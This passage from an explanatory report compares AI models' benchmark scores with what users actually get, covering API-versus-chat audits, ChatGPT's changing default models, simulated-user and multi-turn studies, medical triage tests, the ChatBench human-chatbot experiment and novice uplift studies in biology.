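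In the audit, the chat interfaces got 54.0% of the AA-Omniscience questions, which test settled facts, wrong and trailed the API by 3.9 points. To close that gap, search would have needed to correct a net 7% of the wrong answers, or about one in fourteen. That seems easy to achieve, because the questions are about finance, law, medicine and software, and people have written down the answers somewhere. If search corrected half of the wrong answers, a hypothetical rate, and spoiled none of the right ones, the average score would rise from 46% to 73%, which is 23 points above the API without search.

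By the same reasoning, search would barely help with school science, where the models were already right 99% of the time, or with sycophancy. It can also do harm if the model relies on a page that is wrong or out of date.

Developers can also turn on search in the API. An evaluator who does so will get a higher API score, which could again exceed the chat product's. A published factual accuracy score therefore means little to a user unless the publisher states whether the model could search.

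### Which model a ChatGPT user gets

A reader may see a score for a company's best model and then open a free account that runs a different one.

ChatGPT's default has changed several times within a year. Gizmodo reported that on 11 December 2025, for users of Free and Go, its cheapest paid plan, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some questions to a reasoning model. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna became their default, and according to MacRumors (2026) they got a Think button. Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for the amount of reasoning.

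The next change came on 7 October, when Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts switched to GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Free and Go accounts were to switch to GPT-6 Luna a day later, but at the end of October OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them. Either the rollout had stalled or one of the pages was wrong, and a free user would have had no easy way of telling which. On 23 November, MacRumors reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol had arrived in ChatGPT's Chat tab.

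Whichever Luna free users get, it is not the model behind OpenAI's highest scores. OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Its stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, is available in ordinary chats only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and only at the highest reasoning setting. Plus subscribers can use Astra only in ChatGPT's separate tools for work and programming. Developers can test GPT-5.6 Terra through the API, but nobody can select it in a standard ChatGPT conversation.

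The choice of default model could easily matter more than the interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that GPT-5.6 Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. If the older model had been wrong on 10% of a set of questions, the new one would be wrong on 3.8%. That 6.2-point gain, which would require no change in how people used the chat, is nearly twice the average interface difference.

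Reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored, but it is another setting that free users have to turn on themselves, so people who never press Think may miss much of that benefit. OpenAI's help page does not include the number of free users who press it. Most probably do not, since people tend to leave default settings alone, but this is a guess.

### The dispute over voting information

A company whose model does badly in an API test can reply that the public doesn't use the API. In February 2024, a group called AI Democracy Projects published a test in which it asked models election questions through APIs. Google objected that the test did not exactly represent what consumers experience in web interfaces, according to Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024).

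Google's objection is reasonable in principle, because a product might answer questions about voting rules differently from the bare model. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ by state and county and change with every election. A model that relies on its training will tend to give the previous election's rules, while a product that searches the right official site can give the current ones.

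The audit's results offer Google little support, though. On expert-level facts, Gemini 3 Flash scored lower in the chat interface than through the API, by 1.7 points in its thinking mode and 9.8 in its fast mode, so the web version was, if anything, less accurate. Those figures come from a much newer model than any available in early 2024. They also exclude search and any special treatment of election questions, either of which could make the web version more accurate. Only a test that puts the same election questions to the API and the website could show which answers them more accurately.

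## Tests with scripted or simulated users

Most of the prompt experiments and product audits start from a complete question. Real users leave things out, change their minds and describe symptoms badly, and the effect of these habits is part of the conversation difference (C − R). Evaluators often imitate users instead of recruiting them. A scripted user sends messages researchers wrote in advance. A simulated user is a second language model that receives the facts of a case and plays the person who needs help.

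Simulated users cost very little. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations for an estimated total of about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. By comparison, the Oxford trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) paid each participant £2.25 for at most two conversations. Researchers can also rerun a simulated conversation with a single change, such as added typing errors, which is hardly possible with a real person.

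### A question revealed in pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete tasks and split each into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

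GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it picked the piece that best fitted the conversation and rephrased it. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten conversations per task, and did not tell the models that more information would follow. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Complete question | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
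| Writing Python code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Writing database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Writing commands for other software | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| School mathematics | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control. Scores there averaged 95% of those for the complete question across all the models, so breaking up the tasks had lost little information. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. GPT-4.1 lost between 21 and 47 percentage points on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

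The paper's introduction also gives the drop as 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of only 28%. Those numbers can't be averages over all six tasks, because the best model averaged 78% on the complete questions.

The scoring was generous to the models. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so a model could give several wrong answers first and still get full marks.

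### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts. A model's aptitude on a task is the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten conversations, or roughly its score when a conversation goes well. Its unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Giving models the question in pieces instead of all at once lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad conversations about the same task grew to about 50 points.

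This division can make the loss of ability look smaller than it is for a user. On a task with a right or wrong answer, a model that succeeds in two of ten conversations has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that succeeds in all ten. The result therefore shows that the models could usually still solve the task in some of their conversations, but a user who has only one conversation can expect the model's average performance.

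The transcripts suggest that models answer too early, assume the missing details and then keep relying on what they have written. A model that answers the snowball question once it has the rate and the target will say three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model should start again and get five hours, but it may adjust its first answer instead.

Unreliability was still about 30 points when the randomness of both the model and the simulated user was set to zero. Repeating the information helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received each question in pieces, 76.6% when the user also restated everything in a final message, and 93.0% when it received the complete question at the start. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is going badly to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message.

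Splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause the drop. But the researchers found no drop when they asked for a translation and supplied two more sentences at each turn. They expect the problem to be worst on tasks where each new detail can change the whole answer. None of their six main tasks is a simple factual question, so it would be a mistake to apply the 39% figure to someone who asks when a treaty was signed.

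The models evidently had the ability to solve most of these tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models fail to work out what the user wants. Training results fit this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the complete version. After training, the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance without learning from a stronger model.

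### Users who change their minds

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), two of the same researchers tested a scripted user who could revise an earlier detail or switch to a related task, as well as add new details. The conversation always ended on a question from an existing benchmark, so the usual software could score the answer. The table shows results for GPT-5.5 when each kind of change occurred twice.

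| What the user does | School mathematics | Database queries | Searching documents | Repairing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the complete question at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Adds details later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

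In mathematics, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 3 points when the user added details later, but by 11.5 when the user switched tasks. In document search, the largest drop came when the user only added details. The document search results are based on 100 questions and the software results on 50, so some of the differences could be chance. The model could also make up to 50 searches at every turn, so longer conversations allowed it more searches.

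Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that newer models still have the original problem. They adapted 414 of the original broken-up tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent default for free ChatGPT users. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the information arrived in pieces. Luna lost only 3 points on code but 18 on mathematics and 51 on database queries.

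Tack and colleagues held back details on two occasions, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues divided the tasks into pieces and revealed each one separately. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, which seems odd because they were of very different sizes and came from different companies. Something in the test may be limiting all their scores, possibly the rule that only the last reply counts, which would penalise a model that had already written the query and did not repeat it.

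Chen, Chen and colleagues also had the user suggest a change and then reject it. A shopper who needs four bags might ask about buying two, then decide to stay with four. The right answer doesn't change, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points on average. About 60% of the answers that became wrong after a rejected change contained the rejected detail. Even two harmless clarifying messages lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. People often think aloud like this, and a test that sends the question only once won't measure the effect.

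### Typing errors and anxious wording

The way a person writes can also change the advice they get, even when the medical facts stay the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* with 61 artificial cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or rewrote the messages in uncertain or dramatic language. Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, answered both the original and altered messages.

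Dramatic language had the largest effect. The rate at which models changed their advice about managing the problem at home rose by 12.9 percentage points with dramatic language, 9.8 with uncertain language and 7.0 with typing errors. Many of these changes did no harm. The rate at which models wrongly advised less care rose by 5.9 points with dramatic language, 2.3 with uncertain language and 1.8 with typing errors.

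The typing-error results are easier to interpret than the tone results because a program inserted the errors. A small language model rewrote the messages in a new tone, and it made the dramatic ones 10–15% longer. Gourabathina and colleagues instructed it to keep the medical content, but small changes in meaning could account for some of the effect of tone. The tested models are also old, and stronger ones may cope better with messy writing.

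The average effect of a typing error is small, but it may not be the same for everyone. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

### Vague first messages about symptoms

Leaving out the most important fact is a worse problem than writing an untidy message that contains every relevant one. A person with diabetes who has skipped an insulin dose might write only that they are throwing up and suspect food poisoning. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases of this kind in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. Each opened with a short message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and revealed the danger over the next few turns.

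The researchers ran the cases through three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with no system prompt and then with a short one. The system prompt told the model that, before giving advice, it should ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. It also told the model to challenge dangerous plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. It did not mention any of the four conditions.

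| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

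The one plan that went uncorrected came from a 60-year-old with stomach pain who typed "im foing to drink and sleep". OpenAI's model took "drink" to mean drinking water and recommended small sips.

Giving advice early is not always unsafe, and several replies also contained questions and warnings. The danger is that a patient may read only the part about bland food and close the chat. The twelve results come from four cases with one run per model, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

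Another weakness of a fixed script is that it reveals the important fact at a set point, whether or not the model asks. For the vomiting and leg-pain cases, the researchers therefore also used a simulated patient who gave medical information only when asked. The vomiting patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The models found out about the leg-pain patient's long car journey every time. All the models recognised the danger once the vomiting patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so they missed it in the other conversations because they did not ask the right question.

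Three of the same researchers built a larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026). They turned medical conversations and patient questions from existing collections into 500 cases that present information in up to three steps. At each step, the right action was one of four: ask for more information, recommend home care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 classified each reply by which of these actions it communicated.

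The researchers tested 11 models with only the patient's words and again with a brief instruction to be safe, concise and action-oriented. With the instruction, 10 of the 11 improved on the main score, which gives the four actions equal weight. All 11 improved on plain accuracy, and the average rose from about 46% to 58%. But when the right action was to ask for more information, the models asked only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

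These two percentages probably understate how often the models asked questions. A reply that contains both advice and questions gets only one label. The researchers also capped replies at 300 tokens, which may have cut off 14% of replies without the instruction and 4% with it. Because chatbots tend to put their questions last, some questions may have been missing from the text given to GPT-5.5. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from shorter replies.

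### Whether the provider's instructions could do the user's work

If a few sentences in a system prompt could make a model ask for whatever the user left out, people wouldn't need to learn to write better messages. The two studies of vague complaints partly support this idea. An instruction changed the order of advice and questions in every case where the order had been wrong, with almost no downside.

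Explicitly telling the models to ask what mattered most did not make them find out about the diabetes. CARE-Bench is weaker evidence that instructions don't work, because its prompt never told the models to ask anything. Its request for a brief, action-oriented reply may even have discouraged questions. A prompt written to make the models ask questions could well do better than 33.5%.

The same limit applies to tests with users who change their minds. Tack and colleagues had software restate the user's current wishes at every turn. On database queries where the user switched tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, close to the 80% it reached when given complete questions. But the software got the correct list of wishes from the test itself. A real product would have to infer them from the conversation, which often goes wrong.

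Existing products may already ask some follow-up questions. When Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent the food-poisoning message to ChatGPT itself, the reply began with home care but ended with four questions, including one about major medical conditions. Without the instruction, none of the three API models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. A single reply is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the audits' finding that the API and the chat product can behave differently.

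On this evidence, a provider can make a model ask questions before giving advice, but cannot rely on an instruction to make it ask the question that matters. More questions may also lead some people to give up before they get any advice. Neither study could measure this, because scripted and simulated patients keep answering.

### Simulated patients compared with real ones

The Oxford trial allows a direct comparison of real and simulated users, because the researchers gave the same ten medical scenarios to real people and to a language model playing the patient. The simulated patient consulted one of three chatbots, then named the likely conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

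Simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, while real participants using the same chatbots did so less than 44.2% of the time. Simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

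Bean and colleagues then tested whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. For choosing a course of action, the regression slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did about 10 points better on average. For identifying conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find easier.

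The slopes for the course of action may make the simulation look worse than it was. The correlation equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the simulated scores and divided by that of the human scores. Simulated scores that are nearly all 0% or 100% have a standard deviation close to 50 points. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 25, which is only an assumption, a slope of 0.33 would correspond to a correlation of 0.66. The margins of error are wide, with only ten scenarios per chatbot. For the conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the same calculation would not give a positive correlation.

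A language model told to play a patient is probably too cooperative. Evidence from another setting supports this. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue real meetings and debates. The simulated speakers misunderstood and interrupted one another far less than people do. When told to include such behaviour at a realistic rate, the models included too much of it. Training on human conversations made the simulated speakers repeat themselves too much.

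### Training a simulator on real conversations

Training worked better in ChatBench, where the aim was to predict how often people would get a question right with a chatbot's help. Chang and colleagues trained their simulated user on some of the real conversations they had collected and tested it on questions left out of the training data. The correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose by more than 0.2, to between 0.63 and 0.65.

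Squaring those figures gives about 0.4, so the trained simulator accounted for roughly 40% of the variation between questions. That is useful for deciding which questions to test with people, but not enough to predict the result for any one question. A simulator could also do 15 points better than people on every question and still have a high correlation with their results. The researchers had to collect real conversations before they could train the simulator. A simulator trained on exam-style questions may not behave like a worried patient, so a new subject would probably need new conversations.

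Laban and colleagues believe their simulation understates how often real users have trouble, because the simulated user never misunderstands the model and eventually supplies all the information. Bean and colleagues' results support this for medical advice. But real users can notice a bad answer and object, and many put everything in their first message, which the simulated user never did. The 39% loss could therefore be too high or too low for everyday questions.

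Simulated users are more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring absolute performance. If a model gives worse advice after the simulated user rejects one suggestion in an otherwise unchanged script, or asks better questions after one instruction is added, that change is the likely cause, provided that the researchers have run the test often enough to rule out chance. A developer can use such tests to find a fault and compare possible remedies cheaply. A simulated user's score should not replace the reply score or the user score.

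## Studies of people answering test questions with a chatbot

In the most direct comparison so far, people who put exam questions to GPT-4o in their own words got about 75% of them right. Their score fell between the two that GPT-4o got alone, which were 69% on a few-shot test, where it saw five solved examples and had to reply with a single letter, and 85% when it received the full question and could answer freely.

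These figures are averages over the five subject areas in ChatBench. ChatBench also tested a much weaker model, and people who used it did better on average than the model did alone.

### How the comparison worked

Chang and colleagues chose 396 MMLU questions that had passed two checks for errors. Of these, 228 were on mathematics, from elementary school to college level, 84 were on physics, and 84 were on whether a character in a short story does something clearly wrong.

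The researchers then recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a small open model. The participants didn't know which one they had. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first tried each question on their own. Everyone had to send at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the questions. Each person received $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer.

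They also tested each model alone in three ways, 50 times per question:

- with five solved examples, replying with one letter;
- with no examples, replying with one letter;
- with only the question and its options, replying in free text, from which GPT-4o then extracted the answer.

Because the settings were the same as in the chat window, the free-text result is a good measure of the API score, A. The participants' final answers give the user score, U, for the same questions.

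### Where the few-shot scores were wrong

The table shows the results for people who went straight to the chatbot. Those who first tried the question alone ended up within 6 points of these figures in every row.

| Model and subject | Model alone: five examples, one letter | Model alone: free text | People with the chatbot | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 92% | 78% |
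| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44% | 73% | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 43% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| Llama, high school mathematics | 30% | 64% | 62% | 45% |
| Llama, college mathematics | 30% | 41% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 67% | 46% |
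| Llama, moral scenarios | 31% | 49% | 72% | 79% |

The few-shot scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores differed by 10. Llama's few-shot score was below users' accuracy in every subject, by as much as 43 points in elementary mathematics. GPT-4o's few-shot score was below users' accuracy in mathematics, 12 points above it in physics and close to it for the moral scenarios.

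Small differences in the table may be due to chance. There were only 38 college questions, and people working alone got 28% of them right in the GPT-4o group and 40% in the Llama group. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and the chatbot had no part in these answers, so a difference of 12 points between groups can arise by chance.

Requiring the model to answer with a letter affected its scores more than including solved examples did. Removing the examples while still requiring a letter changed the scores by an average of 4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Letting the model write freely instead of requiring a letter raised the zero-shot score in all ten rows, by an average of 19 points. Keeping the examples but allowing a full reply would probably have produced scores much closer to the free-text ones, although Chang and colleagues did not test that combination.

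### Why a single letter costs so much in mathematics

One question in the study is about a bag with four red and six blue marbles. Someone draws two without putting the first one back. What is the probability that they are the same colour?

Both are red with probability 4/10 × 3/9 = 12/90, and both are blue with probability 6/10 × 5/9 = 30/90. The sum is 42/90, or 7/15, which is option D.

A model that can write freely might produce "12/90" first and build on it, but one that must start with the answer letter has to get from the question to "D" while computing a single token. The model uses the same number of layers for each token, however hard the question is, which limits how many steps it can do when each depends on the one before.

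In high school mathematics, Llama scored 30% when it had to answer with a letter and 64% when it could answer in free text. Guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4o scored nearly the same either way on the physics questions, because they test concepts and need little calculation. A reasoning model should lose less from having to give a letter, but neither of these models was one.

### What went wrong in the conversations

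For GPT-4o, the free-text score was usually too high because it is calculated as if the user typed the whole question. Only 34% of conversations in the study followed the benchmark pattern, in which the first message nearly repeated the question, the reply answered it, and the user submitted that answer. The ban on copying and pasting must have lowered this share. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that people with a real question usually have it in their heads, not in a document. That seems right for a question about a sore knee, but a student with a homework sheet can paste the text or photograph it.

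To find out how people lost accuracy, the researchers examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that a model had answered correctly in free text all 50 times. More than 300 of these conversations were with GPT-4o and 116 were with Llama.

| What the chatbot gave the person | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

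About a third of the errors with GPT-4o arose after the chatbot had given the right answer, so they belong to the decision difference. The other two-thirds belong to the conversation difference, because GPT-4o did not give people the right answer even though it could answer these questions without fail.

The most common cause of failure was that the user asked a related but different question, often leaving out something important. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the failed Llama ones, the user's first real message did not closely restate the original question. Judging how much the rewording mattered would require the same percentages for successful conversations, since many people probably reworded a question and still got it right.

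This can easily happen with another question in the study. A number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the test taker must choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could *not* have been the original number. If a user types the four numbers and asks which one rounds to 500, the chatbot may name any of the three that do, all of which are wrong answers to the test question. Another user might ask only which numbers round to 500 and learn that they run from 450 to 549. That reply is correct, but the user still has to notice that 559 is outside the range.

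GPT-4o also classified the conversations for this analysis, so some of the percentages may be off by a few points.

### When people improved on the chatbot

People also correctly answered questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the person chose the right option on a question where the model's free-text accuracy was below 10%. The chatbot had given the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. The person's messages had apparently led the model to an answer it rarely reached from the question alone. The chatbot's answer improved during about one conversation in ten.

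In the other half, people chose the right option without getting it from the chatbot. Some must have noticed a mistake, and others will have guessed. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

People corrected Llama much more often than GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone answering in free text on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. People using Llama were less accurate than the model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

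This is why the gap between the two models narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama in free text, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama if they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points higher if they tried the question first. In an early trial with 100 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between those using GPT-4o and those using its cheaper version, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers dropped the cheaper one from the main study. A buyer who chose a model on its test results might pay a lot for a small improvement in users' accuracy.

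The test results also did not reliably show which questions people would find hard. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Some of the mismatch was noise, because few people answered each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of around 0.9. A simulated user trained on some of the conversations predicted the rest better, though still far from perfectly.

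### Uplift is a different measure from the gap

The gap is the difference in score between a chatbot alone and people using it, and uplift is the difference between people using it and people without it. In high school mathematics, GPT-4o alone got 85% when answering in free text, people with GPT-4o got 70% and people alone got 41%. The gap was 15 points and the uplift was 29, so these people gained a lot from the model but missed a good deal of what it could do.

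The pattern was reversed for Llama on the moral scenarios. People using Llama scored 72%, which was 23 points above the model's own 49% but 7 points below the 79% scored by people without a chatbot. Users who outperform their chatbot by a wide margin might be better off without it, although the 7-point difference was not statistically significant.

Most people in the study benefited from using the chatbot. Those who first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using it and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

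Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the same data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026), using a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and each person's ability. They estimated the uplift at 24 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Llama. They also concluded that people with GPT-4o do better than GPT-4o alone, and that even a model weaker than the average person can help a great deal.

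Both conclusions depend on how one measures the model. Riedl and Weidmann report 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone but don't mention the answer format. Averaging ChatBench's few-shot letter-only scores over all 396 questions gives the same two numbers. The same calculation for the other conditions gives different results.

| Average over all 396 questions | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
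| Model alone: five examples, one letter | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone: free text | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the chatbot | 78% | 69% |

People using GPT-4o score 7 points higher than the model alone in the first row, but 9 points lower in the second. In the second row, Llama also no longer scores below the average person working alone, who got 55.5%. The uplift figures are the same either way, because they compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't.

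Riedl and Weidmann report that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and they take this as evidence that people do more than adopt its answers. But if those questions were identified by having the model answer with only a letter, many could be mathematics questions that it would have solved in writing, and people could have improved by copying its solution. The free-text analysis by Chang and colleagues is better evidence that conversation sometimes adds something, because it used questions the models failed even when they could write out a full response.

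The finding about individual differences does not depend on the model's own score. Participants' ability with the chatbot correlated only moderately with their ability without it (0.34). The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, so imprecise measurement may explain part of the low figure. The chatbot helped weaker participants most and narrowed the spread of ability by 59%, partly because strong participants had little room to improve.

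People whose messages showed more awareness of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told received better replies and did better with its help, but they did not do detectably better alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that, because this awareness was rated from the messages, the result may only mean that a well-specified message gets a better answer. Either way, a model's user score depends on who the users are, and a company's own engineers could easily get a higher score than the public.

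Both models in this data date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the models of late 2026. Current models get nearly all MMLU questions right, so people using them could hardly do better than the model alone, and any errors they made would have to come from the conversation or from their own decisions. Newer models might be better at noticing that a question is incomplete. But in simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18 points lower in mathematics when it received details one at a time, which suggests that the problem remains.

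### When people could paste the question

In a study that allowed pasting, people did better than the chatbot they were using. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. They had the manual and a chatbot that searched it for relevant passages before answering. The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

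For comparison, the researchers sent each original question to the chatbot once, with no person involved. People using the chatbot scored significantly higher than the chatbot alone with all three models. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models scored differently on their own, but people did about equally well with either.

Most people began by pasting in the question. If the answer looked wrong, they split the question into parts, added context or gave the chatbot a passage from the manual. This is close to starting from the API score and improving on it, which suggests that the loss with GPT-4o in the MMLU study was partly due to the ban on pasting.

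The manual also helped. People reported using it for about a third of their answers, alone or together with the chatbot. Participants in the MMLU study, by contrast, had promised not to consult anything else. Froma and colleagues had no group that used only the manual, so their study doesn't measure uplift. Nine questions about one document are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

People who pasted in a question could still get it wrong if the question was unclear. Scores were lowest on a question about how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The intended answer was the time for a half circle, but the chatbot often gave the time for a full one. Many people reported that time even when the text in front of them said 360 degrees.

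### Novices on biology benchmarks

Long tasks give people time to try several models and check their answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

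Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, so people with models were right about three and a half times as often but still wrong more than four times out of five. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which here gives roughly 0.05 without models and 0.21 with them.

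The scores are low partly because the format is strict. On several benchmarks, a person had to mark each of 4 to 10 statements as true or false and got credit only if every mark was correct. Someone guessing on five statements would get all five right about 3% of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people with only the internet scored 5.1%, which is not far from guessing, and people with models scored 27.7%.

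The models alone often did better still.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

The models received zero-shot prompts on these question sets, so their lead over the people who used them did not come from solved examples in the prompt. More elaborate prompting might have widened that lead.

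Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the models in the wrong way. Most tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices lose a point when they overrule a right answer, and they may have no good way to choose between two conflicting answers.

Part of the deficit would appear even if people just copied the models' answers, because they could use a range of models. Someone who picks one at random can expect the models' average score, not the best model's. On the Human Pathogen test, for which the paper gives the average, novices matched it almost exactly.

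The exception, Humanity's Last Exam, is weak evidence that people add something. The result rests on 18 questions, so 27.8% would mean five right answers. Some participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The novices could also search the web and had up to four hours per question, advantages that a model answering a single prompt doesn't have.

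The study has other weaknesses:

- Only ten people, all without a completed science degree in biology, answered the questions on six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between having models and not having them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the remaining long tasks, usually one each.
- Some participants had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of them than ordinary users would.
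- On one long benchmark, people without models scored slightly higher, 58.2% against 53.4%. Both groups had received a paper containing much of what they needed. The instructions for people also left out a section that counted for part of the models' marks, so those scores are not comparable.
- Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had at least an hour and a half.

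Even so, the uplift was probably real, because the difference was large and appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. The direction of the difference is much more certain than the exact ratio.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% and those without scored about 35%. Access to a model made people slightly better at judging their own answers, but someone who feels certain after a long session with several chatbots may still be wrong more often than right.

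### From written answers to laboratory work

The benefit was much smaller when novices did hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants spent eight weeks on five practical tasks, three of which made up the main measure of success.

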